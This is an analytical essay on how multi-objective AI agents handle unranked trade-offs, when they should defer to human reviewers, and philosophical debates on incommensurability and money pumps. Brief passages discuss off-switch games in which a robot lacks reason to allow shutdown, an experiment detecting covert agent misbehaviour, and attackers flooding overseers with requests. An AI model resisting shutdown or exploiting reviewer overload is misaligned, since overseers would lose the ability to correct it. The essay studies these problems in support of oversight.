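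Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′(U) is how fast that probability rises with U, and P(override) is the probability that the human reverses the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human's decisions follow U closely. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if overrides were random. In the toddler example, the first term is close to zero, so Δ is negative and the car should drive on.

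Designers can't solve this by making the robot unsure of everything. *The Off-Switch Game* shows that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence warrants waits for the human more readily but is less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from, as an agent with a large Pareto front does. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff. A robot that is very certain what an irrational human wants has less reason to let them switch it off, and one that is very uncertain is too inefficient to be useful.

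*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) allows the human and the AI system to have different information. The system always has reason to defer to a human who knows everything it knows, but no reason to defer if it already knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the system defer less. A company that gives its reviewers better data therefore can't assume that a rational agent will consult them more.

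### How reliable the reviewer has to be

The delivery car shows how many mistakes by a reviewer are tolerable. Whatever w is, the totals for A and C add up to 11. The better of the two averages 7.25, so the worse one averages 3.75. A reviewer who picks the better option with probability p therefore yields

7.25p + 3.75(1 − p) = 3.75 + 3.5p.

A car acting alone gets 5.5. If review costs c, in the same units as utility, it pays only when

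p > 0.5 + c/3.5.

To be worth consulting, a reviewer must be right more than 50 per cent of the time when review is free (c = 0) and more than 70 per cent of the time when c is 0.7. If c is 1.75 or more, even a perfect reviewer isn't worth consulting.

Consistency doesn't make a reviewer reliable in this sense. A cautious operator who always picks A chooses correctly for half of the owners, so p is 0.5 and the review adds nothing, however carefully the operator considers each case.

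The formula assumes that mistakes are equally likely whatever w is. People probably make more mistakes when the options are close, and those mistakes matter less. A reviewer who follows the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section would pick the better option about 90 per cent of the time and yield about 7.13. A reviewer who made as many mistakes at random would yield only 6.9. The threshold is therefore slightly too strict for reviewers who mostly make mistakes when the options are close.

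### Approval, veto, policy review and fallback

Human control takes several forms. With *approval before acting*, the agent sends its options and waits until someone picks one. This suits choices that are slow and hard to undo, such as deleting a database. With a *veto period*, the agent announces its choice and acts after a set time, such as two minutes, unless someone objects. With *review of the selection policy*, the human approves the weights or rulebook that the agent will use to choose, but doesn't see the individual choices.

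Wang describes a policy review of this kind for donated livers. Researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules on historical American data. One rule ranked patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for their distance from the donor hospital. For each rule, the researchers recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance and how sick the recipients were. They discarded the dominated rules and left the choice among the others to policymakers. The chosen rule then ranks patients automatically whenever a liver arrives.

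Approval also needs a *safe fallback*, which is what the agent does if nobody answers in time. Suppose a perfect reviewer answers on half of the delivery car's trips, at no cost, and whether they answer is independent of w.

| Arrangement | If nobody answers | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| The car decides alone | (nobody is asked) | 5.5 |
| Approval | the car stays at the depot, worth 0 | 3.6 |
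| Approval | the car takes B | 6.1 |
| Veto | the car takes A | 6.4 |

If the fallback is to stay at the depot, even a perfect reviewer makes things worse than having no reviewer, unless they answer on at least 76 per cent of trips. The veto has the highest average, but whenever the reviewer is away, an owner who cares only about time gets A, which is worth 2 to them, while B is worth 5 to every owner. A veto period is therefore reasonable when a wrong choice is a nuisance, but approval with a tolerable fallback is better when a wrong choice could be a disaster.

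### When to hand over a choice

An agent that can defer needs a rule for when to do so. The simplest rule is a list of actions that always require approval. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for building software around language-model agents, combines such a list with requests made while the agent runs, for instance when it behaves unusually or its costs accumulate.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed a rule that many later methods build on. Their robot asks when more than one option survives a statistical test:

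1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence score.
3. Beforehand, the designers have collected scenarios in which they know the right option, and noted the score the model gave it. They set a cutoff that most of these scores reach. In the basic version, with 400 scenarios and a target of 85 per cent, the cutoff is the 341st highest score.
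4. The robot keeps every option that reaches the cutoff. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a human.

If a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, both may remain as options, and the robot then asks which bowl the person means. The robot chooses the right step at least 85 per cent of the time, as long as new scenarios resemble the collected ones and the human answers correctly.

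A robot with this guarantee can still ask for help often. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which it knew. With a target of 75 per cent, its plans were right in 76 per cent of trials, but it asked for help at 58 per cent of steps and at least once in 92 per cent of trials. A robot that never asked was right in 41 per cent of trials. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reduces these requests by training the language model so that fewer options survive.

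The number of remaining options also doesn't show why they remain. Ren and colleagues mention a person who wants a soda and would be happy with either Coke or Sprite. They extend their guarantee to such cases, but the robot still asks if both drinks reach the cutoff. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists later work that distinguishes ambiguous instructions from tasks that are merely difficult.

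In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) base the decision to ask for help on the probability that help would improve the outcome. The designers set a limit on how often the agent may act alone when help would have been useful. Kiyani and colleagues prove that asking whenever the probability is above some threshold meets this limit with the fewest requests. In practice the agent has to estimate the probability, and it finds out whether help was useful only when it asks. Their algorithm therefore also asks in a small random share of the cases below the threshold, and learns from the results. In tests on medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and mathematics, it asked much less often than a language model that decided for itself when to ask, and it missed useful help at a similar or lower rate. Such an agent could learn not to ask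 about choices that don't matter to people, such as which soda to bring.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, compare the costs directly. If an agent is right with probability q and a wrong action costs W, acting alone costs (1 − q)W on average. If a review costs r, the agent should ask when

q < 1 − r/W.

If making a mistake is four times as bad as asking for a review, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 75 per cent. The formula doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes. Including them would lower the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also found that language models don't follow the rule by default, and that the accuracy at which they switch from asking to acting varies widely between models.

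Wang sketches a trigger for conflicts between values. The agent has several sets of weights that its designers consider reasonable. If every set favours the same option, the agent acts. If the sets favour different options, the agent treats the choice as hard and can pass it to a human. With w at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the delivery car would defer, because 0.4 favours C and 0.6 favours A. With w at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, it would take A. Wang presents this as a concept and hasn't tested it.

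### What the agent needs to know

An agent that understood a conflict well enough might not have to refer it to anyone. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2026) sets out what such an agent would need to know. The paper focuses on cases where no available action satisfies every constraint, so the rules leave too few options rather than too many, but the agent still has to weigh one consideration against another.

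They describe a process in five steps. The agent recognises that a conflict is new, works out what type it is, looks for relevant information, proposes and compares courses of action, and monitors the one it selects. This takes seven kinds of knowledge:

- what the constraints are, and whether people treat each one as a duty or as a cost to weigh against others
- how people's preferences change with the circumstances
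- what else the available equipment could do
- what the current situation is
- how reliable each piece of information is
- what type of conflict it is
- whether a given fact or strategy would help to separate the options.

Jones and colleagues derive the list from scenarios with an uncrewed ship. In one, a sailor has fallen overboard behind a ship that urgently needs to return to base. The ship searches until its fuel runs low. The team simulated 1,000 cases with various weights for rescue and return. Some policies that looked sensible on average turned the ship back after it had spotted the sailor, which violates a widely held norm that a rescuer must not abandon someone they have found. A policy of turning back only if the ship hadn't yet spotted the sailor did nearly as well overall, but a pair of weights for rescue and return can't express this distinction.

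In another scenario, the ship has to stop a pirate attack and also inspect an unidentified object that may drift out of sight. It sends a small drone to mark the object with a beacon, deals with the pirates, and returns to the object later. Nobody has to decide which duty matters more, because the agent has found a way to do both. This is a reason to search for more options before deferring to a human, and to let the reviewer suggest some, as Ren and colleagues' fifth option does.

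The list also helps in designing requests to humans. A reviewer choosing between rescue and return can't apply the norm about spotted sailors unless the request mentions that the ship has spotted one. Jones and colleagues didn't study what people would decide in these scenarios, so their claims about human expectations rest on general norms and their own judgement.

### A human adviser who corrects the rules

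Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, give a human the final say over an agent's moral rules. Their architecture, GRACE, divides an agent into three parts: a moral module that determines which types of action are permissible, a decision-making module that picks the most useful action of those types, and a guard that blocks actions that don't comply. A *moral advisor* sits outside the agent and may be a user, an expert committee, a set of agreed principles or a mixture of these. When the agent does something impermissible, the advisor identifies the action, says what the agent should have done, and gives a reason. The moral module then revises its rules.

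The running example is an AI therapist whose rules require it to protect private data and follow a patient's wishes. When a patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves, the system keeps their location private and does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported the danger, and the moral module adds a rule that preventing foreseeable harm takes priority over privacy.

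The patient then sends a similar message and asks the system not to intervene. The rule about reporting harm now conflicts with the rule about following the patient's wishes, and neither rule ranks above the other. GRACE passes both options to the decision-making module, which might choose based on how serious the risk is or how likely an intervention is to succeed. The advisor can object afterwards. So although a human is the ultimate moral authority in GRACE, the machine makes the choice that the rules leave open.

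This arrangement is reasonable when mistakes are small and the advisor's correction improves many later decisions, but much less so when a patient is in danger, since the correction may come too late. When the stakes are high, designers could have unranked conflicts sent to the advisor immediately and make reporting the danger the fallback. Jahn and colleagues present the architecture mainly through such scenarios and plan to study how it works with real overseers.

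### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, detect malfunctions, remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, and interpret that output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely.

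Article 14 doesn't generally require a human to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exemptions for policing and border control. A high-risk controller in an electricity network could therefore choose among undominated options itself and still comply with Article 14, as long as its overseers could understand, override and stop it.

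The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to self-driving cars, which come under separate EU rules on vehicle approval, but the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it adds to those rules.

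### Choices too fast or too numerous to review

The car in Deb and colleagues' example makes 3,600 decisions an hour. Wang argues that handing every hard choice to a human driver would defeat the purpose of automated driving and could create severe safety hazards, and that much the same probably applies to algorithmic trading, healthcare and military systems.

Such choices are made too quickly for approval or veto, but a human can still review the policy beforehand. The benefit depends on how similar the cases are. If one owner makes a thousand trips and their w never changes, a perfect reviewer who chooses once between A and C gains 1.75 on every trip, less c/1000 for the review. If every trip serves a different customer, with w anywhere from 0 to 1, one fixed choice still averages 5.5 and the review gains nothing. The argument from authority is easier to satisfy, because a person has accepted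 the trade-off in advance and can answer for it.

When each choice can wait for a human but there are too many to review, the agent can send only some of them. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) calculates the expected saving from each review after subtracting the cost of the review and the expected loss from the reviewer's own mistakes. If there is time for k reviews, the best policy is to send the k cases with the largest expected savings, leaving out any where the saving isn't positive. For the delivery car, a perfect review is worth 1.75 if w could be anything from 0 to 1, but only 0.35 if w is already known to be between 0.4 and 0.6. The reviewer should therefore spend their time on the owners whose w is most uncertain. The policy depends on accurate estimates, and if the agent assigns high confidence to a wrong estimate for an owner, it will not send that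 case.

There is some evidence that selective review can be better than reviewing everything. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a 2025 experiment on covert misbehaviour by AI agents found that targeted escalation improved detection by about 15 per cent over blanket oversight, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. This is probably because reviewers with fewer cases each can look more closely at them. The setting was artificial, and the gain might not carry over to ordinary software review or to other false-alarm rates.

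*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource that runs down with use. The p in the reliability threshold then depends on how many requests the agent sends. A reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time is worth consulting at any cost below 1.4. If a long queue reduces the reviewer's accuracy to 60 per cent, that limit falls to 0.35, so each unnecessary request makes the others less valuable. Attackers can also flood the reviewer with requests and wait for a bad one to get through. As a defence, the paper tests adjusting the standard for asking to the reviewer's current workload.

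## Is the leftover choice a tie, a gap in knowledge or a hard choice?

The delivery car should pick, ask or hand the decision to a human depending on why nothing ranks A against C. If its owner is indifferent between them, the car can pick either. If the owner prefers one but the car doesn't know which, it should ask. The owner may also find them incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. Asking can't uncover a preference that doesn't exist, so this case suits human deliberation. A criterion fixed in advance treats all three cases alike. For example, with a weight of 0.6 on safety, the car takes A every time.

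The diagnosis can also affect which option makes sense. Suppose w, the weight on safety, lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If the owner has a precise weight that the car doesn't know, B is a reasonable hedge because it has the smallest maximum regret. But if the owner regards every weight in the range as acceptable, the car has no true weight to get wrong, and no acceptable weight puts B first. An owner whose weight is exactly 0.5 is indifferent between A and C and ranks both above B. So Deb and colleagues' description of the members of a Pareto front as equally good doesn't fit even an indifferent owner.

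### The small-improvement test

Suppose the owner has no preference between A and C, and engineers then improve A slightly. The new option, A+, scores 9.5 for safety and still 2 for time, so it dominates A. If A and C were equal, A+ would also be better than C. So if the owner still doesn't prefer A+ to C, A and C were not equal.

An owner with w = 0.5 responds as an indifferent person should, because A and C both total 5.5 and A+ totals 5.75.

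Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, applies the test to desserts. You taste an apple pie and a lemon sorbet, and neither tastes better to you. Whipped cream improves the pie, but you may still not find the pie tastier than the sorbet. Chang suggests adding more cream if the improvement is too slight to notice. She cites empirical work suggesting that people do make such judgements.

The test assumes *transitivity*, which here means that if A equals C and C equals A+, then A equals A+. An owner could reject this and insist that A equals C and C equals A+, although A+ is better than A. The owner would still satisfy *completeness*, the principle that of any two options, one is better or they are equal. Raleigh (2023), in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, objects that the test can't count against completeness unless we have a separate reason to keep transitivity rather than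 completeness.

A person who is unsure can give the same answers as one who finds the options incommensurable. A+ has a higher total than C only if w is above about 0.48, so an owner who knows only that their weight is between 0.45 and 0.55 can't say which is better. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, similarly argues that "better than" may have no clear boundary, and that the test doesn't distinguish this vagueness from real incomparability. Chang accepts that the test alone is consistent with vagueness. So the test can rule out a tie, but it can't show whether the owner hesitates because of uncertainty, vagueness or incomparability.

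### Why scores alone don't reveal a hard choice

Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers can't identify hard choices, and calls this the *Identification Problem*. One standard way to pursue several objectives is *scalarisation*, which combines all the scores into a single number, as a weighted sum does. This assumes a complete ranking, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so a scalarising agent always finds a preference or a tie.

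Computing the Pareto front leaves options unranked but doesn't explain why. Wang imagines a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each is better on one objective, so both are Pareto-optimal, yet nobody would find the choice hard. He also imagines a shopper who can have either three apples and four oranges or one apple and seven oranges. One shopper may be indifferent and another may find the bundles incommensurable, but neither bundle dominates the other for either shopper. Whether options are incommensurable depends on a person's preferences, which the scores don't capture.

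An agent's *policy entropy* doesn't show whether the options are equal, the agent lacks information or the choice is hard. Entropy is high when the agent gives its possible actions similar probabilities, and Wang points out that this can happen for any of those three reasons.

### Three problems for alignment

Wang derives three problems from this inability. The *blockage problem* is that many ways of aligning an agent require exact weights, but most moral views that recognise several values don't supply them. Experts could all be certain that every w from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable and that none is the correct one. Yet a car with w = 0.51 would rank A above C. Utilitarianism and theories that put principles in a strict order avoid the problem because they settle every trade-off.

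It's less clear how much harm this does. Taking A is acceptable by the experts' standard, so the car hasn't acted wrongly. The danger is that the car will treat the choice as settled, and so refuse a request for C or fail to consult an owner who would want a say.

The *untrustworthiness problem* concerns how people react to such an agent. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Wang argues that we would think something was wrong with the student if he had found this easy, and that we may feel the same about a machine that never finds a choice hard. This is the weakest of the three arguments. Wang concedes that people have long let ordinary programs choose for them without expecting them to recognise hard choices, but replies that AI agents are more general and less closely supervised. Those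 differences are a reason to supervise the agents more closely, and a machine could allay the suspicion just by saying that a choice was hard.

Agents that learn from people's choices face the *unreliability problem*. A traveller who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred it all along, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it after long thought, and the agent can't tell which from the choice alone. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) attributes the problem to how developers collect the data. They generally make people state a preference and don't let them call two answers incomparable, which can make a fully rational person appear irrational.

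Drago and colleagues' method, described earlier, allows "incomparable" as an answer. Wang doubts that this would work for a whole population, because people would have to distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty and indifference, and few have been taught to. Drago and colleagues cite work showing that people put off decisions more often when the options conflict more (Tversky and Shafir) and when they are similarly attractive (Dhar), so putting off a decision doesn't clearly show which of the three is present either.

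### An ensemble of acceptable weights

Wang proposes the ensemble from the previous section, in which an agent holds several sets of weights and treats a choice as hard when those weights favour different options. He bases it on a theory by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who say that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare an undecided person to a jury whose members each have a permissible ranking.

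With three weights, the ensemble responds to the small-improvement test as a person facing a hard choice would:

| Weight on safety | A | A+ | C | A or C? | A+ or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 6.2 | C | C |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.75 | 5.5 | tie | A+ |
| 0.6 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 4.8 | A | A+ |

The small improvement doesn't produce agreement. All three weights favour the improved option only when its safety score is above 12.5.

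However, the ensemble can't detect indifference between A and C. Two options with different scores on safety and time can't tie under more than one weight, so the ensemble classifies options as tied only if their scores are identical. Wang describes such options as completely identical. But people can be indifferent between quite different options, and the ensemble would misclassify these cases.

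It also leaves open whether an agent that hands the choice to a human should include B. The agent could leave B out because it doesn't rank first under any weight. But no single option beats B under all three weights, since B's total of 5 is higher than A's at a weight of 0.4 and higher than C's at 0.6, so the agent could also include it.

The larger difficulty is knowing what the weights represent. Wang distinguishes the ensemble from *robust optimisation*, which assumes that there is one correct set of weights and the agent is uncertain about it. But 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 could be three acceptable weights or three guesses at the correct one, and the totals would be the same. The designers have to know which they are before they can interpret the disagreement as a hard choice.

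### Storing an incomplete ranking

An agent could also keep a record of the owner's preferences alongside its objectives. The record might rank A+ above A and mark C as unranked relative to both. Pairs the owner considers equal would have a separate label. The agent could then tell a tie from a hard choice by checking the record.

Methods for representing such preferences already exist. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes *outranking methods*, which help people decide when several criteria matter. A common technique ranks the options from two points of view and accepts that one option is at least as good as another only if both rankings agree. If the rankings strongly disagree about a pair, the method can treat the two options as incomparable. Wang's argument therefore applies only to agents that have nothing but scores and a way of optimising them.

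A blank in the record can still be ambiguous. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* contrasts outranking with methods that leave a pair unranked only because the person hasn't yet given enough information. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017) defines incomparability as a lack of information, and indifference as information that two things are equally preferred. An agent that followed this definition would keep asking an owner who had already thought about A and C and found neither better, so the record needs separate labels for "considered and unranked" and "not yet asked". Drago and colleagues also warn against confusing incomparability with abstention.

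A record with these labels would avoid the Identification Problem but not the unreliability problem, because its entries are only as reliable as the owner's answers.

### Language models

A language model can readily describe a choice as hard and explain what is at stake. But Wang argues that a model asked about Lisbon and Barcelona is playing the part of a decision-maker by predicting text, and won't itself enjoy the wine or save the money. He says the same of language-model agents that take actions, because they have the same structure. In his view, training a model on written principles doesn't change this, since developers settle the trade-offs during training by combining them into one reward.

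But whether a language-model agent truly weighed its options matters little to someone whose files it has just deleted. To know when to consult that person, the agent only needs to predict accurately which choices people find hard.

Wang accepts that a model could in theory learn to make such predictions from human labels. He doubts that anyone could collect good enough labels, because most people don't know the concept and a small group of trained experts wouldn't represent the public. He also finds no existing study showing that a model can make these predictions. Studies that borrow tests from economics assume that the model either has a preference or is indifferent. Another study identifies cases for discretion by looking for conflicts between principles, which amounts to checking that neither option dominates.

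Wang also argues that choice behaviour alone can't clearly distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. The claim is more convincing for uncertainty, but it is too strong for equality if behaviour includes answers to a series of questions, because the small-improvement test can then rule equality out.

### Perhaps one option is better and nobody knows which

Epistemicists think that when A and C seem incommensurable, either one is better or they are exactly equal, but we don't know which. Forrester's *Epistemicism and Commensurability* (2022) distinguishes this view from two others. Indeterminists, such as John Broome, think that "better than" is vague. Incommensurabilists, among whom Forrester counts Chang, think that neither option is better and that they definitely aren't equal.

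Epistemicists accept that words such as "bald" are vague, but they think that an exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest and that nobody can discover it. "Better than" may have the same kind of hidden boundary.

Chang has two replies to the idea that hard choices are hard because of ignorance. The first is that people have authority over some judgements. If you have tasted the pie and the sorbet and neither tastes better to you right now, it is odd to say that one does taste better and you haven't noticed. The second is that we can be certain enough to act without having knowledge. On your way to work, you may not know that you turned off the kitchen lights, but you can be certain enough not to go back and check. In the same way, she argues, you can be practically certain that neither of two options is better and that they aren't equal.

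The argument from authority works better for desserts than for the delivery car. Owners have some authority over how much they value their own time, but not over how much a cyclist's safety matters. In reply to the second argument, an epistemicist can also say that someone can be practically certain and still be wrong.

Wang sets aside epistemicism, the view that vague terms have sharp boundaries we can't know, but it would change his argument considerably if true. A complete ranking would then exist, and a car that combines its objectives into one weighted score would have the right structure, though it would be mistaken in treating one weight as known. Asking the owner still wouldn't be any more useful, because the owner can't discover the boundary either.

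### Parity

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two options can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In her later account, the idea depends on separating the size of a difference from its direction. The pie and the sorbet differ considerably in how they taste, but the difference favours neither. If they were equal, the size of the difference would be zero. Chang matches each relation with a response:

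| Relation between two options | Size of the difference | Does it favour one? | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is better | more than zero | yes | choose the better one |
| Equal | zero | no | pick either |
| On a par | more than zero | no | commit to one or drift into one |
| Incomparable | there is none to assess | no | "plump" for one, outside the scope of reason |

She uses the word "incommensurable" more narrowly than Wang, for things that no common unit can measure. A choice between such things can be easy. No unit measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime achievement, but the achievement clearly contributes more to a person's well-being.

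Drifting means choosing without the kind of commitment described earlier, for example by taking the easiest path. Chang regards both committing and drifting as rational, although she objects to tossing a coin. This weakens the link between hard choices and human deliberation, because an owner who leaves the car on its default setting has drifted into A, which is permissible on Chang's account.

Parity also creates a problem for the Pareto test. Chang points out that an option can be better in one respect and on a par in all others without being better overall. Suppose D puts passengers at slightly more risk than B, and B puts cyclists at slightly more risk than D. The two routes might be on a par for safety, and B's one-point lead on time wouldn't show that B was better overall. The car eliminates D only because someone has already combined both risks into one safety score. Whoever did so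 may have settled a hard choice before the car computes the Pareto front.

Whether parity exists is disputed. Chang, in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, describes her case for it as an argument by elimination that rules out ignorance and other explanations. Part of that case is the Chaining Argument, which starts with a route clearly worse than C and improves its safety in tiny steps until it becomes A. If no tiny step can turn comparable options into incomparable ones, A and C must be comparable, and if none of the usual three relations holds between them, there must be a fourth. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". By the same reasoning, a heap of sand would never stop being a heap, because removing one grain never makes the difference.

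### Whether a machine can break a tie as an agent does

Swanepoel and Corks adopt Chang's idea that an agent can create a reason by committing to it, and they treat this ability as a mark of agency. In their example, a manager has two equally suitable candidates for a job. She decides to count one candidate's membership of a debating club as her reason to hire that person.

They contrast this with how neural networks that vote on an answer break ties. If equal numbers vote for "dog" and "cat", the program can use several methods:

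- *Logic:* it chooses the animal that was more common in its training photographs.
- *Mathematics:* it compares the networks' average confidence or finds the most similar known photograph.
- *An arbitrary property:* it follows the network with the lowest number in the program's list.
- *Randomness:* it draws a number for each network.

Swanepoel and Corks conclude that none of these creates a reason. That seems right, but their comparison mixes two kinds of tie. The photograph shows either a dog or a cat, however the networks vote. The networks lack the information to tell which, so the logical and mathematical methods, which look for more evidence, are a sensible response. A doctor who couldn't tell whether a tumour was cancerous shouldn't commit to an answer either. Some early systems returned no answer when there was a tie, but critics soon objected, and tie-breaking became a standard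 part of the design.

The hiring example involves a choice between values, but it doesn't make created reasons look attractive, because the rejected candidate could fairly complain that nobody had listed debating among the criteria. Swanepoel and Corks acknowledge that an observer may find the reason arbitrary.

Wang thinks it unhelpful to judge machines by whether they respond to reasons, since he believes no current AI does. His *Resolution Problem* is instead the point from the previous section that machines can't yet form a preference by deliberating. He accepts this as fact based on expert opinion. Tossing a coin doesn't solve the problem, because it produces an action but no preference. If Sartre's student had decided to fight after deliberating, he would also have changed who he was.

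He leaves open whether anyone should build a machine that can. Such a machine might be useful where a human can't decide in time and a random draw is inappropriate. But if its objectives changed, people would find them harder to track, and there may be some trade-offs that only people should make. The benefit is also hard to see for an agent that acts on someone's behalf. The student's commitment matters because he will live the life he chooses. If the delivery car committed itself to speed, its owner and the cyclists on its route would have no new reason to accept C.

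### Which observations would distinguish the cases

A designer could learn a good deal from a few questions, provided that the owner can give answers such as "equal", "not sure" and "neither is better, but they aren't equal". The answers should differ as follows:

| Question | Indifferent | Has a preference the car doesn't know | Lacks information about the routes | Finds them incommensurable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
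| A or C? | equal | names one | not sure | neither, and not equal |
| A+ or C? | A+ | names one | may still not be sure | neither |
| A or C, with full information? | equal | names the same one | names one or says equal | neither, and not equal |

The size of the improvement needed to change the owner's preference is also informative. An indifferent owner prefers any noticeable improvement. An owner whose acceptable weights run from 0.4 to 0.6 wouldn't clearly prefer an improved A until its safety score passed 12.5. In general, if the owner starts to prefer A at a safety score of s, their lowest acceptable weight is 7/(s + 5). Improving C's time score in the same way reveals their highest acceptable weight. A designer could use these answers to set the weights in Wang's ensemble instead of guessing, although an owner who was only unsure of their weight might give the same answers.

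Forced choices are much less informative. If an owner picks A over C half of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula estimates w at 0.5, whatever the reason for the even split. It then predicts the owner will pick A+ over C 56 per cent of the time. Someone who finds the options incommensurable might keep picking at random, and so choose A+ only 50 per cent of the time. It would take about 500 comparisons to tell these two rates apart with the usual statistical reliability. A larger improvement, to 10 for safety and 3 for time, raises the prediction to 73 per cent, and about 35 comparisons would be enough.

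If an owner comes to prefer A after a week's thought without learning any new facts, we can't tell whether they formed that preference or discovered one they already had. Questioning the owner also can't distinguish real incommensurability from the undiscoverable ranking that epistemicists posit, since the owner would stay undecided in both cases. The difference affects what the car should do mainly when B is available, because a hidden true weight, unlike incommensurability, is a reason to hedge.

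## What happens when such choices are made again and again?

An owner might find every weight on safety from 0.4 to 0.6 acceptable. The delivery car is about to take A+, which scores 9.5 for safety and 2 for time, when a dispatcher offers it C instead. Some acceptable weights favour A+ and others favour C, so the car has no preference and may accept. The dispatcher then offers to replace C with A, and the car may accept for the same reason. Neither swap went against the owner's preferences, but the car ends up with A, which A+ dominates because A scores half a point lower for safety and no higher for time.

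If the car decides each offer by a fair coin toss, it has a one-in-four chance of making both swaps. The loss can also grow as more offers arrive. Starting from A, whose scores are (9, 2), the car might move to (2, 6.7), then to (5.2, 2), (2, 4.2), (3.5, 2) and finally (2, 3.1). At every step, at least one acceptable weight slightly favours the new option. Yet C dominates the last option, with a time score nearly six points higher.

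This can't happen to an owner with one exact weight. With w = 0.5, for instance, the car ranks A+ above C, so it doesn't make the first swap.

### The money-pump argument

Philosophers call such a sequence a *money pump*, because a trader could charge a fee for each round. Some use it to argue that rational preferences must be complete, with no gaps like the one between A+ and C. Thornley traces the two-swap version to Ruth Chang in *There are no coherence theorems*.

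That version doesn't force the car to lose anything, since the car may refuse either swap. In a 2022 book on money pumps, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that the mistake is the first swap. Once the car has given up A+, it can't undo that loss, so nothing is wrong with exchanging C for A. A car that foresees the second offer should therefore keep A+, because giving it up might lead to something worse and can't lead to anything the owner prefers.

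This precaution stops the simple pump, but Gustafsson shows that it exposes the agent to a longer one. Let A− be a worse version of A, with scores (8.5, 2), and C− a worse version of C, with scores (2, 8.5). The car starts with A+ and knows that it will get up to four offers. Accepting one ends the sequence.

| Offer | If the car accepts | If the car declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | it gets offer 2 |
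| 2 | A− | it gets offer 3 |
| 3 | C | it gets offer 4 |
| 4 | C− | it keeps A+ |

A cautious car works backwards from the last offer:

1. At offer 4 it has no preference between A+ and C−, so it might take either.
2. At offer 3, declining could therefore lead to C−, which is worse than C, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to C. It would accept C.
3. At offer 2, declining now means getting C. It has no preference between A− and C, so it might take either.
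4. At offer 1, declining could lead to A−, which is worse than A, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to A. It accepts A.

The car has given up A+ for A, although it could have kept A+ by declining every offer.

The doubtful step is the car's precaution at offer 3, where it accepts C because it might otherwise take C− a moment later. The car itself decides whether to take C−, so if it can rely on itself to refuse, it has no reason to accept C as a precaution.

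### Remembering what the agent has passed up

A rule for single choices doesn't settle what an agent should do in a sequence, as *What's hard about the shutdown problem* points out. Thornley proposes adding a rule that the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After swapping A+ for C, the car refuses A because it has already passed up A+. In the longer pump, it can decline all four offers. Once it has turned down C at offer 3, it won't take C− at offer 4.

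Thornley shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent can foresee any situation where every remaining option would be worse than something it had passed up, so it never enters one.

If the car doesn't know what choices lie ahead, the rule can leave it with no permitted action. Suppose the car swaps A+ for C, and a flood then closes C's route and leaves only A and D. Both are worse than A+ under every acceptable weighting, so the rule forbids both. The car needs an exception for such cases. Thornley would blame the loss on missing information, which can also hurt an agent with complete preferences.

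Gustafsson objects to rules of this kind. When the car holds C and considers A, A+ is no longer available. If the owner doesn't prefer C to A, it is hard to see why taking A would be irrational. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who says that rationality demands the rule. But Thornley is concerned with a different claim, that capable artificial agents will have complete preferences. Designers who want to avoid the pump can program the rule whether or not rationality demands it.

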